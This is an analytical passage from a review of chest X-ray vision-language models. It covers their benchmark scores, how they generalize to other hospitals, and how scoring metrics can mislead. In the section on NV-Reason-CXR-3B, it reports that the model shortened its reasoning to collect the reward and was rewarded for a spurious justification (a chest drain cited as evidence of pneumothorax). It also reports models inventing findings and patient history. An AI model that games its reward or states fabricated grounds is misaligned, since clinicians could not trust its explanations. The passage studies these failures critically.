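Lee and colleagues tested the model on X-rays from three collections. The model wrote reports for the MIMIC-CXR and Indiana X-rays. The CheXpert software then extracted labels from these reports and from the reference reports, and the two sets of labels were compared. The Stanford test images had labels but no reports, so the model gave its labels directly. The table shows average F1 scores.

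| Test | X-rays | Findings | CXR-LLaVA | GPT-4-vision | Gemini-Pro-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 3,000 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 518 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Indiana | 3,689 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

CXR-LLaVA had the highest average each time. Lee and colleagues found this unsurprising because the two general models were early previews with no special training on chest X-rays. They did not compare CXR-LLaVA with other specialist models because those might have been trained on the test images.

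The Stanford images allow a more demanding comparison. Three board-certified radiologists averaged 0.62 on the same five findings in an earlier study, and CheXzero, a program that labels X-rays without writing text, averaged 0.61. CXR-LLaVA averaged 0.57, but its average and the radiologists' don't seem to come from the same calculation. The radiologists' figure is the plain mean of their five scores, while CXR-LLaVA's fits a calculation that pools all the cases first, which gives common findings more weight. The plain mean of CXR-LLaVA's five scores is 0.54, so the gap to the radiologists is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

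The same thing happens with the other two averages. The plain mean is 0.72 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.47 on the Indiana collection, because the model does worst on rare findings.

Even a high score for a single finding can be hard to interpret. On MIMIC-CXR, CXR-LLaVA scored 0.86 for cardiomegaly, its best result in any test. The published figures imply that about 73% of the reports that counted toward this score described an enlarged heart, partly because Lee and colleagues left out cases in which a report did not mention the finding. A program that always reported an enlarged heart would have a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.73:

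F1 = 2 × 0.73 × 1 / (0.73 + 1) ≈ 0.84

CXR-LLaVA did only slightly better than that. Its specificity was 0.55, so it called 45% of the normal hearts enlarged. Gemini-Pro-Vision called 96% of them enlarged and still scored 0.78.

On the Stanford images, CXR-LLaVA found 93% of the consolidation cases, but its F1 score for that finding was 0.24. Only 29 of the 518 X-rays showed consolidation. The model detected about 27 of those but also reported consolidation in about 166 of the 489 X-rays that had none, so roughly six out of seven of its positive results were false. When it wrote reports for MIMIC-CXR, it missed more cases of consolidation but had a much lower false-positive rate, with a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.97. The two tests used different patients and reference labels, but the task also differed, and a model may report a finding more readily when it has to give a verdict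 on every finding than when it writes freely.

The 2023 version's scores depended on how the request was worded. When Lee and colleagues tested it on the Stanford images with a plain request for a report, its average score was 0.34. The average rose to 0.40 when the request named the findings to cover, and to 0.46 when a yes-or-no question about each finding followed the report. The score for cardiomegaly rose from 0.34 to 0.59 on the same X-rays, so a user can learn little about the heart from a report that doesn't mention it.

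### The lower score at another hospital

None of the Indiana X-rays were in the training data, and CXR-LLaVA's average F1 score was 0.25 lower on them than on MIMIC-CXR. Much of this drop comes from the different mix of patients, which affects F1 but not balanced accuracy. The table gives both measures, with balanced accuracy calculated from Lee and colleagues' published figures.

| Finding | F1, MIMIC-CXR | F1, Indiana | Balanced accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Balanced accuracy, Indiana |
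|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.86 | 0.62 | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.83 | 0.55 | 86.5% | 83.0% |
| Edema | 0.84 | 0.67 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.63 | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.68 | 0.31 | 79.5% | 64.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.46 | 0.05 | 66.0% | 52.0% |

For cardiomegaly, the F1 score fell by 0.24 while balanced accuracy hardly changed. The model reported the condition less readily, missing more enlarged hearts but raising fewer false alarms. Its detection of pneumonia was, if anything, slightly better in Indiana. Its scores for consolidation and pneumothorax fell on both measures, so it does seem to have detected these two findings less well in the new X-rays. There were few cases of either, so these estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity to consolidation in Indiana runs from 0.09 to 0.58.

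A doctor in Indiana would still notice the change in F1, because it affects how far a positive report deserves trust. Precision follows from the two published figures:

precision = F1 × sensitivity / (2 × sensitivity − F1)

By this calculation, when the model reported a pleural effusion (fluid around a lung), it was right about 81% of the time on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, and 45% of the time on the Indiana collection. The Indiana figure is lower because only about 5% of the X-rays there showed an effusion, even though the model's specificity was higher (0.95, compared with 0.88 on MIMIC-CXR).

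The real losses have several possible causes. Every report the model learned from came from one Boston hospital, and Johnson and colleagues selected patients who had had a chest X-ray in its emergency department. About a third of the images came from portable machines. Disease in such patients may be more advanced and easier to see than in the Indiana patients. The Boston scores may also be a little too high, because the model may have trained on other X-rays of the people in the test set. Lee and colleagues picked the 3,000 test images at random from a collection with about 3.5 examinations per patient.

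Newer models also do worse on patients from hospitals whose data they weren't trained on. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 was trained on public collections from several institutions, but Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues found that it generalized poorly to Mayo Clinic patients. MAIRA-X, a later model, beat it there by 10 percentage points or more on several measures. MAIRA-X was trained on a large amount of Mayo Clinic data, so its advantage could come from training on similar patients, from having more examples, or from both.

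Some of the apparent decline in reading also comes from differences in how hospitals write reports. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) gives results on the Indiana collection for a report-writing model trained on MIMIC-CXR and for the same model trained on Indiana reports. Local training raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with the reference reports, from 0.22 to 0.44, and the pooled F1 score for findings from 0.48 to 0.66. But the unweighted mean F1 across findings fell from 0.23 to 0.18, and the GREEN score fell from 0.61 to 0.59. The two test sets differed in size (3,337 and 668 cases), so small changes mean little. Still, the model appears to have learned Indiana's phrasing and its common findings without getting better at the rare ones.

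### Pneumothorax

CXR-LLaVA detected pneumothorax poorly even on MIMIC-CXR, where it missed about two in three cases (sensitivity 0.35) despite an accuracy of 0.89. On the Indiana collection, its accuracy was 0.95 but its sensitivity was only 0.07. That sensitivity estimate is based on few cases, but even at the top of its confidence interval, 0.19, the model would miss about four in five.

Lee and colleagues suggest that image quality is part of the reason. The model receives images of 512 by 512 pixels in 256 shades of gray, while radiologists use monitors with far more pixels that can show 1,024 or 4,096 shades. The edge of a collapsed lung is a thin line between two dark areas, and shrinking an image can erase it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the difference between Boston and Indiana, since the model received images of the same size from both.

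The X-ray mentioned earlier, on which the model reported fluid around the left lung but not the pneumothorax or the drainage tube, came from the Stanford test images. The model may have left out the tube because the reports it learned from didn't mention tubes, rather than because it failed to see it. Leaving out the pneumothorax was a failure, which the authors call clinically significant.

The two omissions make each other worse. A doctor who sees a drainage tube knows that someone has already treated this side of the chest for air or fluid, and now needs to find out how much remains. A report that mentions only an effusion suggests that the patient hasn't been treated yet. Every statement in it about the effusion could be true, and the model, if asked, could give a sound explanation of why the pale area is fluid, but that explanation would not lead the doctor to look for air.

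The miss also did not affect the model's average for the Stanford images. Lee and colleagues left pneumothorax out of that test because fewer than 5% of the images showed one. The average of 0.57 covers atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion.

### Three radiologists and 50 X-rays

Labels only record whether a report mentions a finding, so Lee and colleagues also asked three radiologists to judge whole reports. They drew 25 normal and 25 abnormal X-rays at random from the Indiana collection and showed each one twice, in random order, once with the model's report and once with the original. Each radiologist rated every report on a four-point scale, which gave 150 ratings of the model's reports and 150 of the originals.

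| Rating | CXR-LLaVA | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as it stands | 77 (51.3%) | 81 (54.0%) |
| Acceptable after minor revision | 32 (21.3%) | 45 (30.0%) |
| Acceptable after major revision | 8 (5.3%) | 6 (4.0%) |
| Unacceptable | 33 (22.0%) | 18 (12.0%) |

Lee and colleagues counted the top two ratings as success in "autonomous reporting". The model's reports succeeded in 72.7% of ratings and the original reports in 84.0%, a statistically significant difference. The share of reports that needed no changes was almost the same, but the radiologists rejected the model's reports nearly twice as often as the originals. For a doctor deciding whether to rely on a report without checking it, the rejection rate matters more than the share that needed no changes.

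The radiologists also found 12% of the original reports unacceptable. The Indiana collection has nearly two images for each report, but Lee and colleagues used only frontal ones, so some of these reports may have been rejected because they described something visible only on a side view. The ratings show whether another radiologist would accept the text for the frontal image, which is not quite the same as whether the text is true.

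Fifty X-rays are enough to show that the model often writes a usable report and that its reports are, on the whole, worse than a radiologist's, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the three radiologists had always agreed, their 150 ratings would carry no more information than 50, and the 95% confidence interval around the 72.7% success rate would run from about 60% to 85%. If the ratings were fully independent, it would run from about 66% to 80%. The correct interval is probably between these two in width.

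Half of the X-rays were normal, and the published totals combine them with the abnormal ones. Normal X-rays are easier to report, because a few standard sentences are usually enough. If the radiologists had passed every report on a normal X-ray, only 34 of their 75 ratings for the abnormal ones (45%) would have been passes, but the real figure is unknown. The study is also no use for judging reports on rare emergencies, because a random draw of 25 abnormal X-rays may well have contained no pneumothorax.

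A larger study can detect smaller differences. Nine radiologists reviewed MAIRA-X's reports on 600 examinations, with three reviews of each, and found critical errors in 4.6% of them, compared with 3.0% of the original reports. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues showed that this difference was unlikely to be due to chance. But MAIRA-X is a different model, and it was tested at the hospitals whose data it was trained on, so the result does not show that CXR-LLaVA is any safer.

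### Reports tested, explanations untested

In all of these tests, Lee and colleagues examined what the model reported. They did not test its answers to "why" questions, which could be poor even if its reports are good.

Suppose the model reports pneumonia and, when a doctor asks why, replies that there is consolidation in the right lower lobe. Someone checking this answer would have to establish whether the consolidation is there, whether it is in that lobe, whether it favors pneumonia over other conditions that can look the same, and whether the model would have reported pneumonia without it. The label tests cover only the first point, since the labeling software ignores location. The radiologists' ratings also cover location if the report mentions it, but the radiologists never saw a follow-up answer.

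As with LLaVA-Med, GPT-4 wrote CXR-LLaVA's training examples of diagnostic reasoning from text alone, without a radiologist explaining how they had weighed one diagnosis against another. A model trained on these examples can learn which diagnoses go with which findings, but its explanation is only as reliable as its detection of the finding, and CXR-LLaVA detected pneumothorax very poorly.

Lee and colleagues designed CXR-LLaVA to suggest possible diagnoses and recommend further imaging, but wrote in 2023 that they could not assess either ability because no suitable dataset seemed to exist.

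Two published examples come closest to filling this gap. In one, the model described nodules in both lungs, suggested metastasis or infection, and recommended a CT scan. In the other, it reported consolidation in the right upper lobe and proposed pneumonia. The authors judged both suggestions reasonable. But the model missed a small nodule in the second patient's left lung, which could have mattered more than the pneumonia. The authors also chose both cases, so the examples show what the model can do but not how often it does so.

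An independent team, Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), later found that the model's diagnoses did not always match its reports. In *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, they tested it on 38 lung nodules, and it found 3. Its lists of possible diagnoses mentioned findings that its own report did not include and referred to a patient history nobody had given it, although GPT-4 had been instructed to remove that kind of history from the training reports. The team did not count how often this happened, but a reader can check for it by comparing the reasons the model gives with the findings in its report.

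Lee and colleagues list hallucination among the model's inherent limits. They write that they do not know which conditions make it most likely or how to prevent it, and that the model "must not be used for clinical purposes without extensive validation".

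## What training on chest X-rays improves

CXR-LLaVA's encoder, projector and language model were all trained on chest X-rays, so its results do not show which part of the training helped. Such training can change what the vision encoder distinguishes, for example a lung edge from a rib, or how the model reasons from a finding to a diagnosis. It can also change the vocabulary and style of the text, and a model that learns only these will sound more like a radiologist without detecting anything new.

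Researchers can separate these effects by training several versions of one model that differ in only one way. LLaVA-Rad's developers did this for the encoder and the wording of the reports in their 2024 chest X-ray model, and Sharma and colleagues did it for reasoning.

### Changing only the encoder

Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues built LLaVA-Rad at Microsoft, Stanford and the University of Washington, and describe it in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model* (2024). The model follows the LLaVA design and uses a seven-billion-parameter language model. The figures here come from their June 2024 preprint; *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025.

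The developers first pre-trained the encoder with contrastive learning on 697,435 image-text pairs from seven collections. Only two of these, MIMIC-CXR and the Spanish collection PadChest, include radiologists' reports. The other five have labels, which the developers turned into stock sentences such as "There is evidence of pneumothorax". More than a third of the pairs use these sentences, which don't give the location of the finding. The developers then trained the projector and the language model on MIMIC-CXR alone.

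They repeated the training with different encoders and had each version write reports for MIMIC-CXR test images. In the table, the findings score is a pooled F1 across the 14 CheXpert labels and the wording score is ROUGE-L, both out of 100.

| Encoder | Findings (F1) | Wording (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all seven collections | 57.3 | 30.6 |
| Trained on MIMIC-CXR only | 55.5 | 30.6 |
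| No training on chest X-rays | 55.6 | 30.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 49.8 | 29.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | 49.6 | 29.3 |

The complete model beat the version with CLIP by 7.5 points, and the version whose encoder had no chest X-ray training beat the CLIP version by 5.8. LLaVA-Rad's encoder started from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million general images, and it takes images of 518 by 518 pixels, while LLaVA-Med typically uses 224 or 336. The version without chest X-ray training presumably kept both features. If so, most of the advantage over CLIP came from a better starting network and higher-resolution images, and training on the 697,000 pairs added only 1.7 points.

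Even those 1.7 points are uncertain, because repeated training runs of one LLaVA-Med version differed by more than five points on a small set of questions. The plain mean across the 14 labels follows the same pattern, at 39.5 for the complete model, 38.5 without chest X-ray training and 30.5 with CLIP.

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also tested the encoders without a language model, by having them match X-rays to the right reports. LLaVA-Rad's encoder did best, followed by BiomedCLIP and then CLIP. However, the version that used BiomedCLIP wrote reports no better than those from the version that used CLIP. LLaVA-Rad's encoder also had an advantage in the matching test because it had trained on other reports from the same hospital.

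Even with a better encoder, LLaVA-Rad made many errors. When GPT-4 compared the model's reports with the radiologists', it found only 6.8% of the model's reports free of clinically significant errors.

### Better wording without better findings

Two other versions of LLaVA-Rad differed only in how the developers had prepared the training reports. The first learned from reports that simple rules had split into sections, and the second from reports that GPT-4 had reorganized and cleaned up. The first scored higher for wording (31.0 versus 26.3), mainly because the test reports had gone through the same rules, but it was no better at detecting findings (55.7 versus 56.2).

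Another version had a trained encoder and projector, but its language model had not been trained on reports. It scored 16.4 for wording, about half the complete model's score, and 50.6 for findings. The version with CLIP, whose language model had been trained on all the reports, wrote much more like a radiologist but scored slightly lower for findings. A doctor who judged the two by style would therefore have trusted the one with the slightly lower findings score.

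Training the language model also helped with findings, since the complete model reached 57.3. But some of that increase may have come from the "indication", the doctor's stated reason for ordering the X-ray, which the developers also gave the model in the last stage of training.

### What reports teach that one image cannot show

An indication can name the finding that the model is supposed to detect. One example from Zambrano Chaves and colleagues reads "Small right apical pneumothorax after lung biopsy", and a model given this text can report the pneumothorax without detecting it in the image. Radiologists have the same information, so giving it to a model is realistic, but LLaVA-Rad's scores then partly measure how well it uses the request form.

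References to earlier scans in training reports cause a different problem. If a radiologist wrote that the heart size "remains unchanged", the model learns to write "unchanged" about a patient whose earlier X-ray it was never given.

LLaVA-Rad's developers, like CXR-LLaVA's, told GPT-4 to remove such comparisons, but the example in their instructions leaves one in. The original report compares two X-rays and describes a pneumothorax that has shrunk from 14 to 10 millimeters and a bruised area of lung that is "grossly stable". The rewritten version, which GPT-4 was supposed to imitate, omits the shrinkage but keeps "grossly stable". It also keeps the 10-millimeter measurement, although a model that receives only a resized image has no scale to measure with. The final training set combined 237,073 rewritten texts with 162,969 from which nobody had removed the comparisons.

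Deperrois and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to earlier exams from RadVLM's training and test reports. This makes the test fairer to a model that receives only one image. MAIRA-2 can take earlier images as input, but it received only the current one in their test and seemed to do worse.

### Learning from radiologists' spoken reasoning

Radiology reports leave out most of the reasoning that led to them. To record that reasoning, Sharma and colleagues asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to think aloud while they read X-rays from Stanford. The readers dragged a cursor over the areas they were considering, and software linked each marked point to the words spoken at that moment. The dataset, CheXthought, holds 103,592 reasoning traces for 50,312 X-rays. A typical trace has 117 words and 66 marked points, and took 5.3 minutes. The points show where readers chose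 to point, which can differ from where they looked.

These traces are richer than reports but share some of their problems. About 84% refer to change over time, and where the patient's history was available, 55% mention it. Training a model to produce such traces from the image alone again rewards it for mentioning facts it was not given. The readers also agreed much less on some findings than on others. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 for pneumothorax but only 0.30 for pneumonia, so the dataset offers no consistent standard for when an image shows pneumonia.

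Sharma and colleagues ran the clearest experiment so far on training a model to reason about chest X-rays. They trained four versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All four used the same images and settings, and only the text paired with the images differed. They tested the models on 600 X-rays, half of them normal, from MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, a collection published by the US National Institutes of Health. The results date from April 2026 and are in percent.

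| Training text | Accuracy, all X-rays | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, abnormal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.3 | 76.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Reasoning written by GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Radiologists' reports | 50.5 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Radiologists' spoken reasoning | 52.3 | 55.7 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Spoken reasoning with marked points | 62.7 | 71.0 | 54.3 | 59.3 |

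A program that called every X-ray normal would have an overall accuracy of 50%, so the last three columns are more informative. Training the original model on ordinary reports raised its accuracy on abnormal X-rays from 4.3% to 51.7%, but also caused many more false alarms on normal ones.

Training on spoken reasoning did not clearly improve accuracy over training on reports. Overall accuracy differed by 1.8 points, well within the margin of error. The version trained on spoken reasoning scored higher on ChestX-ray14 (64.3% compared with 57.7%) but lower on MIMIC-CXR (40.3% compared with 43.3%). Its explanations did improve, and radiologists rated its reasoning above that of the original model and the version trained on GPT-5.2's text. They did not rate the version trained on reports, because it does not write out its reasoning.

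GPT-5.2's reasoning was poor training material. GPT-5.2 wrote it from the X-rays, without a radiologist's report, so its mistakes probably went into the training data. The trained model reported disease more often than the original model but was frequently wrong, and it recognized only a third of the normal X-rays as normal.

Adding the marked points to the spoken reasoning raised overall accuracy by about ten percentage points. Nearly all of this gain came from MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy on normal X-rays rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. On ChestX-ray14, overall accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The marks therefore seem to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms on MIMIC-CXR.

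Sharma and colleagues found no sign that the marks taught the model to use the same parts of the image as a radiologist. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image influenced an output, and compared its maps with the readers' marks on 300 X-rays. The average correlation was 0.08 for the version without marked points and zero for the version with them. Grad-CAM is an imperfect guide, as Zambrano Chaves and colleagues point out, so this result does not rule out a change in which regions the model uses. Still, a model that writes out the location of a finding has not necessarily used that location to reach its answer. In a separate test that covered up the relevant area, both versions usually stopped reporting the finding.

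### Rewards for the right labels

When NVIDIA's developers trained NV-Reason-CXR-3B in 2025, they had recordings of radiologists describing their thoughts on only 100 X-rays, with 7 to 12 minutes of audio for each. They used the recordings mainly as examples of style for a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which rewrote 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports as if a radiologist were thinking aloud.

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* gives an example of the rewriting. The original report mentions a small pneumothorax, a chest tube, some fluid, a patch of possible collapse and an enlarged heart, and describes the left side as clear. The rewritten version covers the whole chest, describing the windpipe as open and the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs as normal, although the original mentions none of them. It also places the pneumothorax in the lower part of the lung, although the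 original gives only the side. GPT-OSS-120B added the normal findings because its instructions called for comments on the absence of abnormalities as well as their presence.

A model trained on such text learns to describe a complete and orderly examination. The text follows the order a radiologist would use, but radiologists never confirmed many of its observations. The developers acknowledge that the added length can introduce noise and mild speculation, but argue that the volume and variety of examples compensate for these problems. They used the same language model to write about 500,000 follow-up questions and answers, including "where" and "why" questions.

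The next stage, reinforcement learning, used no reasoning text at all. For each X-ray, the model wrote 16 answers, each with a reasoning trace and a final list of labels. Software scored each answer, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The score was:

reward = label overlap × format + length penalty

label overlap = labels in both lists / labels in either list

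The overlap compares the model's labels with the labels software extracted from the radiologist's report. The format term is 1 if the answer has its reasoning and labels in the right places, and 0 otherwise. The length penalty is zero for answers of 400 tokens or more and falls toward −1 as they get shorter. If the correct labels are pneumothorax and support devices, and the model lists both but adds pleural effusion, the overlap is 2/3. If that answer is correctly formatted and 300 tokens long, the length penalty is −0.25 and the reward is about 0.42.

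This formula doesn't check the reasons an answer gives. Two answers of normal length that list exactly the right labels both receive a reward of 1, even if one bases its diagnosis of pneumothorax on a visible lung edge and the other on a chest drain. Training then reinforces every word of both equally, including the second answer's bad reason. Drains are common in patients with a pneumothorax, so the bad reason will often lead to the right label and earn the full reward.

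NV-Reason-CXR-3B made this mistake in one case, when it reported a pneumothorax that was not there and, asked for its evidence, pointed to a chest drain. The developers suggest that the model had learned to associate the two, and argue that showing its reasoning lets readers catch such errors. A reader could catch this one because the stated reason was obviously weak. If the model had cited a lung edge that did not exist, a reader would have had to check the image to notice.

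Without the length penalty, the model soon learned to cut its reasoning short once it had the labels right, skipping the airways, bones and other normal areas. It evidently did not need all of that text to earn the reward. The penalty restored the length, but it is based on the number of tokens, not on whether the text is true.

The rewards did improve detection. The table gives the mean F1 for five common findings on 518 Stanford X-rays that were not in the training data. The original model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 26.9 when asked about each finding separately.

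| Rewritten reports used | Score before rewards | Score after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 40.7 | 59.8 |
| 100,000 | 49.7 | 60.6 |

(The paper prints 48.5 as the average for 100,000 reports before rewards, but its scores for the five findings average 49.7.)

Training on four times as many rewritten reports gave a nine-point advantage before the reward stage but less than one point after it. Most of the model's final skill at labeling could therefore come from the labels, and little from the reasoning text. The reward stage also used 227,000 examinations, more than twice as many as the earlier stage, so some of the gain may come from the additional images. The developers did not train a version on labels alone, which would have shown whether writing out its reasoning helps the model find disease.

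The rewards also did not improve the score for every finding. The pneumonia score rose from 14.8 to 44.4 and the pneumothorax score from 40.0 to 57.1, but the fracture score fell from 28.6 to 20.0.

### Specialist and general models on the same X-rays

MedGemma can be compared directly with Gemma 3, the general model Google trained it from. Google used medical images and texts to update first the vision encoder and then the language model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the versions released in July 2025. The table shows mean F1 scores across five findings for the first two collections and three for ChestX-ray14. "4B" and "27B" mean 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

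| X-rays | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (2,461) | 40.5 | 26.7 | 40.2 | 25.0 | 31.9 |
| CheXpert (668) | 48.1 | 32.6 | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ChestX-ray14 (1,962) | 50.1 | 32.0 | 45.3 | 31.4 | 39.2 |

MedGemma beat Gemma 3 at both sizes on all three collections, including the two that were not in its training data. It also beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that medical training helps a model detect findings, but Google changed both the encoder and the language model, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro is old by now, so its scores are a poor guide to how newer general models would perform.

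Detecting a finding and locating it are separate skills. Sellergren and colleagues asked several models to draw boxes around parts of the chest and measured the overlap with the correct boxes on a scale from 0 to 1. MedGemma 4B scored 0.03, while Qwen3-VL 4B, a general model of similar size, scored 0.09. MedGemma 27B, the only MedGemma version trained on such boxes, scored 0.16. If a doctor asks MedGemma 4B to mark the area behind its answer, the box will probably be inaccurate.

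Training on specific tasks can make a model better at locating anatomy on chest X-rays. Deperrois and colleagues trained RadVLM on about a million pairs of images and instructions, 80,000 of which asked for the position of a body part. RadVLM scored 85.3 out of 100 for locating anatomy, while MAIRA-2, which had no such training data, scored 19.8. RadVLM scored only 35.7 for locating abnormalities, which matters more for explanations because they usually depend on where the abnormality is. It still beat the other models they tested on this task.

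RadVLM also wrote better reports than LLaVA-OneVision, the general model it started from, with a GREEN score of 24.9 compared with 11.9. But the developers updated every part of the model at once, so the improvement reflects both better detection and more familiar wording.

Chatbots trained on chest X-rays can do worse than general models. In January 2026, Khovanova and colleagues published a comparison of chatbots on 83 X-rays from Moscow, 38 of which showed lung nodules that CT had confirmed. CXR-LLaVA had an accuracy of 55.4%, barely above the 54.2% that always answering "no nodule" would score. XrayGPT, another chest X-ray chatbot from 2023, scored 50.6%. All five general systems in the study did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 65.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B each reached 60.2%, and Perplexity, a search engine and chatbot that draws on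 several language models, reached 59.0%.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the models were not all tested the same way. The general models only had to answer yes or no to whether there was a nodule. CXR-LLaVA was counted as detecting a nodule only if it answered yes and its report or list of diagnoses also mentioned a pale area, which made a low sensitivity more likely. The general models are also much larger and newer than CXR-LLaVA, which may explain the result better than specialist training being of little value.

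The best accuracy in the study, 71.1%, came from both BiomedCLIP, used as a classifier, and MedRAX, in which a language model calls on separate image-reading programs. Both systems gave probabilities, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the test images, an advantage the chatbots did not have.

MedGemma 1.5, a later version of Google's model, was 58.5% accurate on the 600 X-rays that Sharma and colleagues used in April 2026, not significantly below the 62.7% of their own best version. On another set of 300 X-rays, radiologists rated MedGemma 1.5 above GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 for locating findings correctly, but below both for supporting its conclusions with evidence.

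### What model size and test images leave open

The comparisons that change one thing at a time show that medical training helps a model of a given size detect common findings, and that marked points can help further. They do not show that training a model to write out its reasoning makes it more accurate.

The role of size is less clear. For detection, it seems to matter little among specialist models. MedGemma 27B was about as good as MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA-Rad outscored Med-PaLM M, a Google model with 84 billion parameters, by 57.3 to 53.6 across the 14 labels, though Med-PaLM M was slightly ahead on the five most common findings. Larger models did better on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions with images of many kinds. In tests by Sellergren and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 67.5% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.9% and MedGemma 27B 33.0%. Medical training had added only three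 points to Gemma 3's score. Explaining a diagnosis takes both detection and medical reasoning, and none of these studies gave a model as large as o3 the same chest X-ray training as a small one.

Differences in training goals also complicate comparisons between specialist models. When NVIDIA's developers tested MedGemma 4B on the five Stanford findings, it scored 49.4, compared with 60.6 for their own NV-Reason-CXR-3B. But they had rewarded their model for producing the kind of labels used to score the test, while Google trained MedGemma for several medical specialties.

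The choice of test images can affect a score more than the choice of model. MedGemma 4B scored 40.5 on one set of MIMIC-CXR images and 88.9 on another, for the same five findings. The second set was smaller, and radiologists had checked its labels. A model's ranking can also change with the test set. In February 2026, MedGemma 4B had the highest GREEN score on the Indiana collection on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray models, but ranked only near the middle on reports from Stanford. A hospital choosing between models would learn more from running them on its own X-rays than from comparing published scores.

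## Scoring an explanation against a radiologist's report

Scores such as F1, ROUGE-L and GREEN compare a model's text with a radiologist's reference report on the same X-ray, without using the image. A small invented case shows how much these scores differ in the mistakes they can detect.

| Reference report | Model's text |
|---|---|
| Small left pneumothorax. Left pleural effusion. The heart is normal. | No pneumothorax. Right pleural effusion. The heart is enlarged. |

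All three of the model's statements are wrong. It misses the pneumothorax, puts the fluid on the wrong side and invents an enlarged heart.

### Overlap in words

The oldest scores measure shared wording. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. Here that series is "pneumothorax pleural effusion the heart is", six words long. The reference has ten words and the model's text has nine:

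ROUGE-L = 2 × 6 / (10 + 9) ≈ 0.63

The report "A tiny pneumothorax and fluid on the left. Normal cardiac silhouette" is correct but worded differently from the reference. It shares only three words with the reference in the same order and scores 0.29, less than half as much as the text that gets everything wrong.

BERTScore is meant to solve this by comparing the meanings of words, which a language model represents as vectors. In an example from the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (2026), "no evidence of collapsed lung" can score highly when the reference has "no pneumothorax seen". According to the same review, BERTScore can also give high scores to plausible statements that are false.

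### Labels and unmentioned findings

Label scores ignore wording and compare only the CheXpert labels that software extracts from each text.

| Label | Reference | Model's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Present | Absent | Missed |
| Pleural effusion | Present | Present | Correct |
| Cardiomegaly | Absent | Present | False alarm |

With one correct finding, one miss and one false alarm, precision and sensitivity are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.50. The effusion counts as correct because the labels don't include a side. If the side had to match, the fluid on the right would be a false alarm and the fluid on the left a miss. The model would then have no correct findings, and its F1 would be 0.

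Suppose the model drops the words "No pneumothorax" and never mentions the condition. The patient still has one. A score that treats silence as "absent" stays at 0.50. But Lee and colleagues used a different rule for CXR-LLaVA's reports. They excluded every case in which the labeling software found no mention of a finding or marked it as uncertain. Under this rule the pneumothorax disappears from the calculation, which leaves one correct finding and one false alarm:

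F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The score has gone up, although the omission remains and the text is no better.

The rule is defensible because an omission from a report is ambiguous. But it means that CXR-LLaVA's sensitivity of 0.35 for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR covers only the cases in which its report clearly affirmed or ruled out the condition. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and the model's reports identify it in 21, rule it out in 39 and don't mention it in 40. Sensitivity under the rule is 21/60, or 0.35, although the model found only 21% of the cases. The rule can also hide fabrications, because an invented enlarged heart doesn't lower the model's score if the reference report doesn't mention the heart.

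The rule also means that Lee and colleagues scored different models on different X-rays. On the Indiana collection, Gemini-Pro-Vision has no score for pneumothorax because the rule left it no positive cases, although there were positive cases for CXR-LLaVA and GPT-4-vision. A model that gives definite answers less often is scored on fewer cases, and perhaps easier ones.

CXR-LLaVA's F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from a study that counts unmentioned findings as "absent". Studies also differ in labeling software, the number of findings (usually 14 or 5) and the method of averaging, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (2026).

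### Entities and relations

A finer comparison needs to record where a finding is. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) turns each report into a network of entities and relations. An entity is a word or phrase that names either a part of the body or an observation, and each observation is marked as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The relations between entities are "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of". For example, "effusion" is located at "pleural", and "left" modifies "pleural". Radiologists marked up 500 reports in this way, and Jain and colleagues trained software on them to do the same.

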